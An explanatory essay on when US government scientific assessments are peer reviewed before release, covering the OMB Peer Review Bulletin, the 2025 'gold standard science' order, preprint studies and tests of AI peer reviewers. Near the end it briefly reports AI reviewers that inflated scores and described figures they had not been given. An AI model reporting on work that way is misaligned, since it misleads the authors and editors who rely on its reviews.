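# Government Scientific Assessments Released Before Peer Review, and What Their Record Means for Frontier AI Evaluations

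## What an official assessment is and where peer review fits

Governments have to answer many questions that are partly scientific, such as how much of a chemical people can safely drink or how quickly the climate is warming. An official assessment is a document in which a government body weighs the evidence on such a question and states a scientific conclusion as its own or under its name. Regulators, courts, companies and the press rely on these documents.

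Peer review is the usual check on this kind of work. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it as evaluation by independent experts in the field who had no part in developing the product. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, a 2005 briefing for members of Congress, the US government has no official definition that covers every agency, but all the agencies' versions call for reviewers with enough technical competence and no unresolved conflict of interest. Hardly anyone objects to peer review in principle, and President Trump's 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" includes unbiased peer review among its nine tenets (EPA 2026). People mostly disagree about whether reviewers must finish before the government publishes, and what follows if they do not.

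### Studies, assessments and tests of AI models

A single study answers a narrow question with new data. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how well the COVID-19 vaccine protected adults in the winter of 2025–26. Stobbe (2026), in *COVID-19 vaccine study that was blocked from CDC journal is published elsewhere*, reported that the vaccine was about 55% effective against hospitalisation with COVID-19 and cut visits to emergency departments and urgent care clinics by half. These estimates apply to one vaccine in one winter and depend on one method.

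The standard US definition of a scientific assessment comes from the *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), or Peer Review Bulletin, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget instructs agencies on reviewing science before they release it. The bulletin defines an assessment as an evaluation of a body of knowledge that typically combines many data sets, models and assumptions, and uses professional judgment to fill gaps in the information.

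EPA's assessment of PFNA is typical. PFNA is a long-lasting "forever chemical" found in drinking water systems that serve about 26 million Americans. Scientists in IRIS, the agency's chemical assessment programme, spent five years collecting and reviewing studies for the *IRIS Toxicological Review of Perfluorononanoic Acid (PFNA) and Related Salts* (2023). According to the investigative newsroom ProPublica, they concluded that PFNA lowers birth weight and, based on animal evidence, probably damages the liver and the male reproductive system. They also calculated how much PFNA people could take in without harm, a number regulators need to set limits for drinking water or for cleaning up polluted sites. No single experiment yields that number, so scientists have to decide which studies to trust, how far results in animals carry over to people, and how wide a safety margin to leave.

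For this reason, the Office of Management and Budget describes an assessment as an agency's scientific judgment about the accumulated evidence rather than as scientific fact. It is also why an assessment needs its own review. The studies in it have usually passed peer review, but their reviewers never saw how the agency would combine them.

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of what one of the most capable AI models can do, or how safely it behaves. It is more like a single study than an assessment, because the testers take new measurements of one version of a product, which its developer may replace within months. A reviewer would want to know whether the tasks measure the ability in question and whether the testers got the model's best performance. Governments run such tests (in the US through CAISI, now CAISSI, a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology,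 NIST), and so do developers, who describe theirs in a system card, a report published with the model. A test becomes something like an official assessment when a government body combines several results and states under its own name that a model is, for example, dangerous or behind its rivals.

Journal review is new to this field. In September 2025, an editorial in *Nature* (volume 645, number 8081) welcomed R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the first major large language model to go through peer review at a journal.

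### The checks a draft can pass through

Internal clearance normally comes first. Colleagues check the draft for errors, and managers decide whether the agency will endorse it. EPA's *Peer Review Handbook* (2015) has separate entries for these steps, which it calls internal peer review and internal management review. These reviewers know the data well, but they work for the agency publishing the assessment. The Peer Review Bulletin quotes the National Academy of Sciences as saying that internal reviewers "may feel constrained by organizational concerns".

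Outsiders could learn little about whether the CDC vaccine study's method was sound from either its internal clearance or the later decision to stop it. The agency had scheduled the study for 19 March 2026 in its own journal, the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. It had already cleared a scientific review involving dozens of scientists, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in The Washington Post's *CDC won’t publish report showing covid shots cut likelihood of hospital visits*. Jay Bhattacharya, who was running the CDC temporarily, then delayed it over its observational method, and the journal never published it. A health department spokesman attributed the rejection to the journal's own editorial assessment, but people familiar with the review described it differently. The journal had recently published a flu vaccine study that used the same method, although an official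 said that Bhattacharya had not been in a position to review that study and would have raised the same concerns.

In journal review, the editors rather than the agency choose the reviewers. They send a manuscript to outside specialists and use the comments to decide whether it is good enough, and important enough, to publish. *JAMA Network Open* published the vaccine study in June 2026, which showed that independent editors would accept the work but did not end the argument over its design. Political appointees had called the design too vulnerable to false assumptions, Stobbe reported, while many public health researchers consider it reliable after decades of use.

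Journal review has other limits as a check on official science. Some journals review papers much more thoroughly than others, and reviewers often do not see the underlying data or models. They may also not ask about what a regulator most needs to know, such as how uncertain a result is. The Office of Management and Budget therefore tells agencies that publication in a journal does not by itself make further review unnecessary.

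An agency can also commission a review, by letter or by panel. Letter reviewers write separately, which is quicker and suits a draft that stays within one discipline. Panel members deliberate and can learn from each other, and the budget office prefers panels where time and money allow. Both kinds of reviewer work from a "charge", the agency's written instructions on what to examine, and they do best when it contains specific technical questions. Commissioned review suits an assessment better than journal review because the agency can ask specialists about how the evidence was weighed as well as about each result.

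The drawback is that the agency controls much of the process. It writes the charge and often picks the reviewers, and its officials make the final decision on what to change. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's auditors found in 2001 that staff of the Science Advisory Board, which reviews EPA's science, did not routinely make sure that panel members' financial disclosures were complete. Members reportedly did not have to disclose earlier positions on the subject until the panel first met, after the agency had chosen them. A panel also cannot say what the policy should be. Officials decide how much precaution to build into a limit, and the charge is supposed to make that clear.

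A national academy, a learned body that advises government, can review an agency's draft or write the assessment itself. At the US National Academies, a draft goes to outside experts once all its authors are satisfied with it. The authors must consider every comment and submit a revised text, which one or two other experts then evaluate as impartial arbiters. Until the review is over, the authors may not disclose even the findings to the public or the sponsor. The Academies ask reviewers whether the evidence and argument are sound and whether the text answers the question set, not whether they agree with the findings. They publish the reviewers' names but keep the comments confidential, so outsiders cannot see which objections the authors rejected.

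Public comment lets anyone submit remarks on a draft. It can bring in data the agency missed, and it makes objections public early. It is a poor substitute for peer review because the people who know a field best may not comment. An agency could receive thousands of comments without one qualified and impartial specialist having read the draft closely.

### Four orders of review and release

Any of these checks can come before or after publication, and an agency can skip most of them. There are four possible orders for peer review and release.

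1. Reviewed, then released. The National Academies release all their reports this way.
2. Released as an open draft, reviewed, then adopted. EPA's programme for assessing chemicals works like this, and EPA's *Toxicological Review of Perfluorodecanoic Acid (PFDA) and Related Salts* (2024), on a close relative of PFNA, is one of its finished products.
3. Released as a finding, and reviewed later or never. The US Department of Energy published its 2025 climate report before outside specialists had reviewed it.
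4. Not released at all. NIST never published the report on a 2024 exercise in which invited testers attacked AI systems to find their weaknesses, as one of those testers recounts in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025).

Only a label separates an open draft from a released finding. When EPA posts drafts and comments for review, it attaches a notice that the material has not been formally disseminated and should not be read as agency policy. The notice works as long as people respect it, but if officials quote the draft in a decision the next week, they are treating it as a finding despite the notice.

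An open draft may also never be officially adopted. The Biden administration commissioned a study of the harms of alcohol to inform the national dietary guidelines, and the researchers released a draft in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A government-commissioned study found risks from drinking* (2026), the alcohol industry campaigned against it and a House committee called it "fraught with bias". The guidelines came out in early 2026 without featuring its findings. The health department denies sidelining the study and says it considered it along with the rest of the evidence. The researchers published their findings in a journal in June 2026, but the study still lacks the official standing its sponsors intended.

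The reasons for not releasing a document are usually hard to establish from outside. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the NIST case told *Wired* that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and NIST declined to comment. The reason is less clear for the PFNA assessment. ProPublica obtained an internal document that listed the final version as "completed and ready to post" in mid-April 2025. In May, EPA announced that it would rescind and reconsider the drinking water limit for PFNA. The agency said it would publish the report once it was final. In August 2026, its website still listed the assessment at step six of seven.

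Peer review also applies only to the version reviewed, so revising an assessment can change the order of review and release. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (2026), EPA reopened its peer-reviewed evaluation of formaldehyde to make a new risk calculation and maintained that the new draft needed no peer review. The group is a sharp critic of the administration. If its account is accurate, the earlier review does not cover the new calculation.

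### Unreviewed and wrong are different things

Peer review affects how confident a reader should be in a finding, not whether the finding is true. Suppose an agency writes 100 drafts and 20 of them contain a serious error. If reviewers catch half of the errors and the authors fix them, 10 flawed documents remain. An unreviewed draft from this agency is right four times out of five, and a reviewed one is still wrong one time in ten. Real agencies will have other rates, but as long as reviewers catch some errors and miss others, some unreviewed drafts will be right and some reviewed ones will be wrong.

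In both real cases here, the numbers stayed about the same after review. EPA's final PFNA report kept the calculations from the public draft, despite an industry group's objections to how the draft had interpreted the evidence on birth weight and the liver. In the vaccine study, the vaccine cut hospital visits by about half, both when officials blocked the study and when the journal published it. Review was still worthwhile, because nobody could have been sure beforehand that the numbers would hold. An unreviewed finding lacks one reason to believe it, but that is weaker than a reason to think it false, and peer review doesn't prove a finding true.

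The order of release and review matters because people act on documents as soon as they appear. State and local agencies may respond to a federal risk assessment, and the Office of Management and Budget notes that a technology's commercial viability can depend on how the government characterises it. The sums at stake can be large. The chemical company Solvay agreed to pay more than $393 million, without admitting liability, to settle with New Jersey over contamination at a plant after the state found high levels of PFNA nearby. EPA's figure for a safe dose could strongly influence the next such case.

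AI models spread faster still. DeepSeek described R1 in a preprint, a paper posted without peer review, in January 2025, and the reviewed version came out that September. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The reviewed paper came with details DeepSeek had not given before, including a training cost equivalent to $294,000 on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. If the reviewers had found a serious fault, nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

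When review comes late, authors also have more to lose by changing their minds. The budget office advises agencies to get a review before they announce their regulatory options, while they can still correct technical errors and before interest groups have committed to their positions. Where possible, it suggests having specialists review the choice of data and the design of a model before anyone runs it. Judges and legislators also have less reason to second-guess an agency that has already given its critics a fair hearing.

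Waiting for peer review can also cause harm. In the invented example, 80 of the 100 drafts were right from the start, and if those drafts were warnings, people stayed exposed to the hazard during review. How long an agency should wait depends on how much harm the delay allows and how hard it would be to undo what people do in response to a mistaken finding.

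## The US rules on review before release

Until 2005 the US government had no common rule on when an agency had to get its science reviewed. According to the Office of Management and Budget, some agencies had their own policies but did not always follow them. The Peer Review Bulletin took effect in June 2005 and still governs federal science. The federal health department confirmed in its September 2026 report on scientific standards that it follows the Bulletin (HHS, 2026).

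An agency applies the Bulletin by asking a series of questions about a document, and for most of them the agency stops if the answer is "no". Suppose scientists at a health agency have combined 40 studies of playground surfaces made from recycled tyres. Their draft concludes that the dust makes asthma worse in young children. If schools acted on this conclusion, they would spend about $700 million in one year replacing the surfaces.

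### Which documents need review

The agency starts by asking whether the document contains scientific information. This covers facts, data, models and assessments from any discipline, including the social sciences, in any medium, so a web page or a video can count. An opinion doesn't count if the agency makes clear that it is an individual's opinion. The tyre report contains findings, so the agency must move on to the next question.

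The next question is whether the document states an official view. Papers that government scientists publish under their own names need no review under the Bulletin if they carry a notice that the conclusions are the authors' own. Studies by consultants, companies and universities are also outside the rules until an agency adopts them. If our agency had relied on a university study to tell parents that the tyre surfaces cause asthma attacks, it would have had to make sure the study had been adequately reviewed.

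The rules also apply only when an agency "disseminates" information, meaning that it distributes the information to the public or sponsors someone else to do so. Sending the tyre draft to colleagues at EPA does not count, nor does releasing it in response to a freedom of information request. An open draft does not count either if it carries a notice like the one EPA attaches to its drafts. If the draft bears closely on a pending policy decision, the notice must appear on every page, and agencies must discourage states, companies and foreign bodies from using the draft in the meantime.

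The exclusion of press releases is more awkward. An agency that announced the danger of tyre surfaces only in a press release would not need peer review. The rules would apply if it later posted the underlying report, but by then parents would already have seen the news.

Scientific information is "influential" if the agency can reasonably determine that it has, or will have, a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions. The tyre report qualifies because thousands of school districts would use it to decide what to do about their playgrounds.

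The strictest rules cover highly influential scientific assessments. An assessment qualifies if its potential impact exceeds $500 million in any one year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) included the second test partly because agencies often cannot predict a document's economic effect. OMB did not define "controversial", and the word probably covers any disputed assessment. The head of OMB's regulatory branch, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, can also determine that an assessment qualifies, so an agency cannot avoid the strictest rules simply by forecasting a low impact.

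The tyre report qualifies for the stricter level of review on cost alone. A single new study of one playground would need only the basic level, however much money depended on it, because it is not an assessment. The same may be true of government tests of AI models.

### What the agency must do and publish

| | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|
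| Reviewers | Experts who took no part in the draft; the agency checks their conflicts of interest | The same, but with no scientists from the agency itself and as little repeated use of the same people as possible |
| Form | The agency chooses, for example letters or a panel | The agency chooses, but must give reviewers enough background to understand the data, methods and assumptions |
| Public access to the draft | Optional | Public comment during the review and a public meeting, whenever feasible and appropriate |
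| What the agency publishes | The charge, the reviewers' names and affiliations, their report, and any response | The same, plus the reviewers' credentials and a written response, which is compulsory |

The ban on an agency's own scientists reviewing its work has one exception. The agency may use a leading scientist from a sister agency in the same department if nobody else has the expertise and the scientist has no management or policy role. The department's secretary or deputy secretary must approve this in writing.

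Agencies must name the reviewers but need not reveal who wrote which comment, a compromise between candour and openness. Unlike at the National Academies, outsiders can read the reviewers' objections. If the reviewers report as a group, the report must include dissenting views.

The agency would first list the tyre report on its online peer review agenda, which it must update at least every six months. The entry would give the planned timing, the likely number of reviewers and the expertise they need, and the public could comment on the plan. The agency might then recruit seven specialists in asthma, air sampling and statistics. In its charge to them, it would ask whether the 40 studies support the conclusion and how uncertain that conclusion is. It could not ask them whether schools should dig up their playgrounds, because that is a policy question.

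The agency would post the draft with its notice, take public comments until a fixed date and hold a meeting where anyone interested could speak to the reviewers. It would also send the reviewers any comments that raised significant scientific issues. If the reviewers objected that several of the studies had not separated tyre dust from traffic fumes, the agency could change the draft or reject the objection, but it would have to explain its decision in writing. It would post the explanation on its website, where readers could compare it with the reviewers' report. It could then release the final version as a finding.

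The Office of Management and Budget does not let agencies replace the panel with public comments on a published draft, although that would be quicker, because nobody chooses the commenters for their expertise or checks their interests. Worried parents and companies that make tyre surfaces would write in, but an epidemiologist with no stake might not.

### The ways out

Some influential documents are exempt from review. The best known exemption covers certain information on national security, foreign affairs and trade negotiations, where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. Others cover routine statistics, budget and financial information, and most decisions on individual licences and permits. Cost-benefit analyses of regulations are also exempt because other parts of government already check them, but the original data and models in them are not exempt.

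Time-sensitive health and safety findings are exempt too, and the agency itself decides what is time-sensitive. The budget office's example is a finding based mainly on a recent clinical trial whose design had passed peer review before the trial began, so only the result is new. The tyre report would be a weak candidate for this exemption, because its 40 studies accumulated over years. If 30 children had gone to hospital after playing on a newly laid surface, the agency could warn parents the same day.

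An exemption covers one release of a finding, not later uses of it. If the agency later used its emergency warning to support a regulation on playground surfaces, it would then have to get the science reviewed, unless another exemption applied.

Instead of running its own review, an agency may also rely on a National Academies report or ask the Academies to review its draft. It may use another procedure if the head of the regulatory branch approves it after consulting the White House science office.

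Finally, the head of the agency can waive or defer the requirements if there is a "compelling rationale". The budget office expected this to be rare and gave unavoidable legal deadlines as an example. Deadlines that an agency accepted in a legal settlement ordinarily do not count, since it should have negotiated enough time for review. Where an exception was justified, the office preferred a deferral to a waiver. A deferral lets the agency lawfully publish before review, but the agency must record it on its public agenda and hold the review as soon as practicable.

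Agencies make most of these decisions about their own documents by design. The budget office's first proposal, in 2003, was stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have required agencies to give the office advance notice of studies that might need review, and excluded some reviewers who held research grants from the agency. Critics feared a centralised system that politicians or regulated companies could manipulate, and some suspected that the real purpose was to slow regulation. The budget office received nearly 200 comments and gave agencies much more discretion in the next version, which other commenters then called too weak.

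### Who can enforce the rules

Nobody can enforce the Bulletin in court, because the budget office wrote it for the "internal management" of the executive branch and stated that it creates no enforceable rights. If our agency posted the tyre report without any review, the manufacturers could not sue over that. The remaining checks are administrative. Agencies report to the budget office every December on how many reviews they held and how often they used waivers and deferrals. An agency that bases a regulation on influential science must also certify in the official record how it complied, and a company that sues over the regulation can point to any gaps.

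The manufacturers can also ask for corrections under the Information Quality Act, the law behind the Bulletin. Congress passed the Act in December 2000 as a section of a spending bill, and few people noticed it at the time. It required the budget office to write guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies publish. Agencies also had to write their own guidelines and set up a procedure for affected people to request corrections.

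Under the budget office's 2002 guidelines, agencies can presume that information is objective if it has passed independent peer review, although someone seeking a correction can rebut the presumption with persuasive evidence. If the tyre report had passed such a review, the agency would have had this presumption in its favour in any dispute over the report. This advantage is probably the strongest practical reason to follow the Bulletin.

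The budget office tightened the correction procedure in 2019. Agencies should now answer requests within 120 days and respond to each argument, according to *White House Moves to Strengthen Information Quality Act*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They should also share draft answers with the budget office, and the officials who made a decision should not hear the appeal against it. The courts have offered little further help. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by the Salt Institute, a trade group that wanted the government to correct its advice on salt and blood pressure. The court held that the Information Quality Act gives outsiders no legal right to accurate information. The House has since passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which would require the budget office to update its guidelines within a year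 of enactment.

People can sue over violations of the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act generally applies when an agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get the group's collective advice, so it can cover a review panel or a group that writes an assessment. It normally doesn't cover reviewers who each send in a separate letter. The agency must give the group a charter, balance the points of view among its members, and protect its advice from inappropriate influence by special interests or the officials who appointed it. The group must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and make its papers and minutes available. A federal judge has ruled that the Department of Energy violated the act with the group that wrote its 2025 climate report.

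### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump added to these rules on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It opens by complaining that the CDC accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools, that the fisheries service relied on a worst-case projection of whale numbers that the service itself believed was very likely wrong, and that agencies used an extreme climate scenario. These complaints are about outside influence and pessimistic assumptions, not missing peer review, and most of the order's detailed rules deal with assumptions and openness.

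Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential science, including source code, as far as the law and practical limits allow. They must document how uncertainty carries through their models. They may base decisions on highly unlikely scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise relevant. Agencies also had to restore the scientific integrity policies in place just before President Biden took office in January 2021, and recheck his administration's scientific evaluations against the new standards.

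The Bulletin remains the main rule on when an agency must have an assessment reviewed, because Trump did not change the timing of peer review for assessments. Guidance from the White House science office (OSTP, 2025) defines unbiased peer review as happening before "funding, publication, or dissemination", but the specific duties it gives agencies concern grants and contracts.

One clause of the order directs agency heads to publish, in a timely manner, the data, analyses and conclusions of influential science that their agencies produce or use. This could matter a great deal for assessments that agencies finish but do not release. The Bulletin imposes no such duty, since it only sets conditions for documents that an agency chooses to release. Read literally, the clause seems to cover EPA's unreleased final assessment of PFNA. But agency heads judge what is practicable, and the order creates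 no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The most heated argument is over who judges violations. Each agency head must choose a "senior appointee", normally a political appointee, to oversee the process for handling alleged breaches and correcting scientific information. The appointee can refer staff for discipline. They may consult scientists when designing the process but do not have to. On national security, military and foreign affairs, the order applies only as far as the agency head decides it should.

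Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has defended this arrangement as democratic, arguing that people appointed to represent the public should help direct research that taxpayers pay for. Other supporters focus more on the order's aims. Marlo Lewis, quoted in CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, called it a "sea-change" for a system in which too many published results fail when others repeat the work. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, welcomed it as a way to reform a scientific culture that resists change.

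Critics mostly accept the nine tenets but object to who applies them. PEER, a group that supports public employees who raise environmental concerns, pointed out that the appointees need no scientific expertise and that the order provides no way to appeal their decisions. Both points match the order's text, although an agency could add an appeal to its own process. Kratsios has a good case on which research the government should fund, but a much weaker one on whether a finding is correct, because winning an election does not give an official the expertise to judge, for example, how much tyre dust a child can safely breathe.

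In *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science*, seven science leaders writing as individuals (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) shared the order's aims and asked agencies to apply the tenets mainly to findings on which many studies converge. They pointed out that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might not have met every tenet individually, but together they settled the question. The same problem could affect assessments, because an official who applied the tenets to one study at a time could discard most of the 40 tyre studies and announce that no good evidence remained. The group also warned that agencies must hold critics of a finding to the same standard as its authors, or the result will be "double standards and not gold standards".

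Daniel (2025) reported in *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* that the agencies' first plans mostly continued policies they already had. However, the National Institutes of Health was considering a change to its internal clearance, under which it would stop approving the scientific content of its researchers' papers and check only that they complied with policy and regulations. This would give scientists more freedom but remove one check on their work.

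In June 2025 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US weather and climate agency, also cited the order in a banner redirecting visitors from its public information site climate.gov, which it had closed. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the administration has never explained which part of the standard the site failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026), the White House spokesman Kush Desai responded to critics in general, saying the administration was keeping political agendas out of policymaking. He accused scientists who had stayed silent during the pandemic of being "either delusional or partisan hacks".

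### A British rule that starts from publication

Government Social Research, the British civil service's professional body for social researchers, has a publication protocol meant to prevent departments from withholding or delaying research they carry out or commission. Departments should publish the research whatever it found, normally within 12 weeks of agreeing the final text, and keep ministers' comments separate from it. The protocol leaves quality checks largely to the departments and has nothing like the Bulletin's strict tier, which requires outside reviewers and published responses.

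A British department is supposed to publish the results of its own survey even if it dislikes them, but no outside panel has to read them first. A US agency must get an important assessment reviewed before release, but it can then leave the reviewed version unpublished for years without breaching the Bulletin.

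## What peer review catches and what it misses

The Peer Review Bulletin can add months to an assessment, so it matters how much review improves the document. Researchers have studied this mostly with journal papers in medicine. Some have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many the reviewers noticed. Others have compared preprints with their published versions.

### Errors planted on purpose

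Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that the trial had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who wanted to reject a paper had spotted this error, but fewer than 40% of the others had.

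The researchers also gave some reviewers a course or a self-teaching package, and neither helped much. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles systematic reviews of medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Reviewers may be limited more by time than by skill. In a *BMJ* training trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent a little under two hours on each manuscript, whether or not they had been trained.

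Several reviewers catch more errors than one. A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors has caught about 29%. If reviewers with that success rate worked independently and every error were equally easy to spot, three would find about 64% between them and seven would find about 91%. Real groups will fall short, because nearly everyone notices some errors and hardly anyone notices others.

### Preprints and their published versions

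Planted errors don't show how often ordinary drafts are wrong. For that, *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and journal abstracts of 184 papers from the first months of COVID-19. Four people marked and graded every change in meaning. Most changes were small. A main conclusion changed in a major way in 17.2% of the papers on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the papers on other subjects, and the new conclusion contradicted the old one in only one of the 184 papers.

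*Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) covered clinical studies posted in September 2020, and *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) covered randomised trials of COVID-19 drugs. The largest comparison, *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026), used a large language model to extract the claims from each preprint's abstract and its published version, and people checked a sample of 550.

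| Comparison | Pairs | What changed by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 | A main conclusion, in a major way: 7.2% (other subjects) and 17.2% (COVID-19) |
| Janda and colleagues | 547 | The interpretation: 3.8%; the main numerical results, where comparable: 18.9% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 | The size of an effect: nine trials; the overall conclusion: none |
| *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* | 72,644 | The main claim: 10.2% substantially, 50.0% slightly |

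Numbers change more often than conclusions. Malički, Jerončić and colleagues found the same pattern in *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, which pooled 67 studies published between 1978 and 2024. The reported rates of change vary partly because researchers start from different drafts. Brierley and colleagues used the first version posted, while Janda and colleagues used the last one before the journal accepted the paper, when authors might already have fixed mistakes that readers had pointed out. Early pandemic work may also have been less reliable. Davidson and colleagues cite a study of 139 COVID-19 papers that found the abstract's conclusion changed between versions 24% of the time.

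These figures leave out the papers that never reached a journal. Of the 1,399 new preprints that Janda and colleagues started with, 23% were still unpublished two years later. In *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research*, researchers with unpublished preprints most often gave rejection by journals as the reason. So some of the worst drafts are probably missing from the comparisons. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on preprints, made this objection to the 72,644-paper study and added that authors may also improve a paper on their own or after hearing from readers. The comparisons therefore can't isolate the effect of peer review, as Brierley and colleagues say of their own.

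A paper may come through review unchanged because it was right to begin with or because its reviewers missed its errors. After the *BMJ* experiment, it would be rash to assume that the paper was right.

Even taken at face value, a rate of one changed conclusion in ten may be too high for some purposes. B. Ian Hutchins, whose team found that about 90% of data points survive review, told the University of Wisconsin–Madison that the acceptable risk depends on the stakes of the decision. A scientist choosing what to read next can tolerate that rate more easily than an official setting a limit for drinking water.

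### AI reviewers

In 2026 several groups tested how well AI models catch planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them at about 30 cents a paper. The weakest, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions. From one paper Litvak had removed the researchers' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system noted that some measures might be unreported.

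This is far above the 29% that the *BMJ* reviewers caught, but the papers and errors were different, and no human reviewers took Litvak's test. Litvak also did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and an author or editor would have to work out which ones mattered. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result across eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. The best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models combined caught 83.3%. When the researchers opened their tool to the public, users liked more of its comments than they disliked, and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicking.

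In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Most of the AI systems they tested had false alarm rates below 10%. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in how many errors they caught, so the quality of an agency's AI review could depend heavily on which model it picked. In astrophysics, the systems were worst at catching misreported citations, such as a sentence that reverses what the cited paper concluded. The best system on these errors, which was required to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 47% of them, and no other system caught more than 27%. Fetching papers gave no such lead in machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

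The AI reviewers audited in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) did much worse. They failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

### From journal papers to government assessments

An official assessment is usually much longer than any of these papers. Zubeldia and colleagues excluded preprints longer than 20 pages, but an assessment can run to hundreds. A reviewer with two hours could not read the 40 studies behind the tyre report, let alone check whether the agency had described them correctly.

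The errors are probably different too. In a document that combines many sources, the damaging ones are likely to be a study left out, a study misdescribed or a weak study given too much weight. The first two resemble the deletions and citation errors that gave the AI systems the most trouble. Schroter and colleagues also warned that human reviewers tend to miss errors about a study's context. A reviewer has to know the field already to notice that a review of 40 studies on tyre dust has missed a 41st, which is a good reason to recruit specialists.

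A journal editor has little stake in a paper's result and can reject it. Reviewers of a government draft normally only advise, and the agency they advise may have a policy that depends on the conclusion. Much of journals' effect on quality may come from rejecting papers, a step that government assessments often lack.

Government review has some advantages over journal review. An agency can give a panel several months, a precise charge and a meeting, and under the Bulletin's strict tier it has to reply to the review in writing. None of the experiments above tested a panel like that, so we can't infer from them whether it would find three errors in nine or eight.

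### Access to data, and who does the reviewing

Adding reviewers helps only with errors that a reader could find in the text. Suppose an analyst working on the tyre report copied one result with the wrong sign, so that a study linking the surfaces to less asthma was counted as linking them to more. The table in the report would look normal whether seven specialists read it or 70. One reviewer with the agency's spreadsheet and the original papers might find the mistake in a day.

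*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* describes a project called COMPARE, which checked 67 recent trials from the top five medical journals against the plans the researchers had written in advance. In 58 of them, the published outcomes differed from the planned ones. Switching outcomes lets researchers pick whichever result looks best, and the journals' reviewers had let it through.

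Access to tools helps for the same reason. When Zubeldia and colleagues let one model open files and run code, it caught 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, compared with 79% when it could only read the text. The test covered only 15 papers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Reviewers and readers often lack this access. Brierley and colleagues found that data availability was limited in 38% of the papers they sampled. Many authors offered their data only on request, and some links did not work. Requiring agencies to publish data and source code, as the 2025 executive order does, could therefore improve accuracy more than an eighth reviewer would, provided that someone has time to use them.

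An agency can also decide the outcome of a review through its choice of reviewers, even if all of them are qualified. Suppose 100 specialists could review the tyre report, and 30 of them think studies of this design can never show that dust causes asthma. A panel of seven drawn at random would include at least one of these sceptics about 93% of the time, but an official who chose the names could appoint seven sceptics or none. Both panels would have excellent credentials and no financial conflicts, and they would probably reach opposite conclusions.

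Good credentials don't guarantee a careful reading either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with the scores editors gave their 2,856 reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics did not predict who wrote better reviews. An agency choosing reviewers would learn more from candidates' past reviews.

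### The case against peer review

Some critics think peer review has never earned its reputation. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, as saying that "if peer review was a drug it would never be allowed onto the market". *Peer Review: Publication’s Gold Standard* reports that a 2003 Cochrane review found little evidence that editorial peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, and notes that *Science* published two fraudulent stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-suk. In Times Higher Education's *Preprints ‘largely unchanged’ by peer review, even during Covid*, Jonathon Coates, who worked on the comparison by Brierley and colleagues, suggested that the small changes to conclusions raise questions about the money and researchers' time spent on review.

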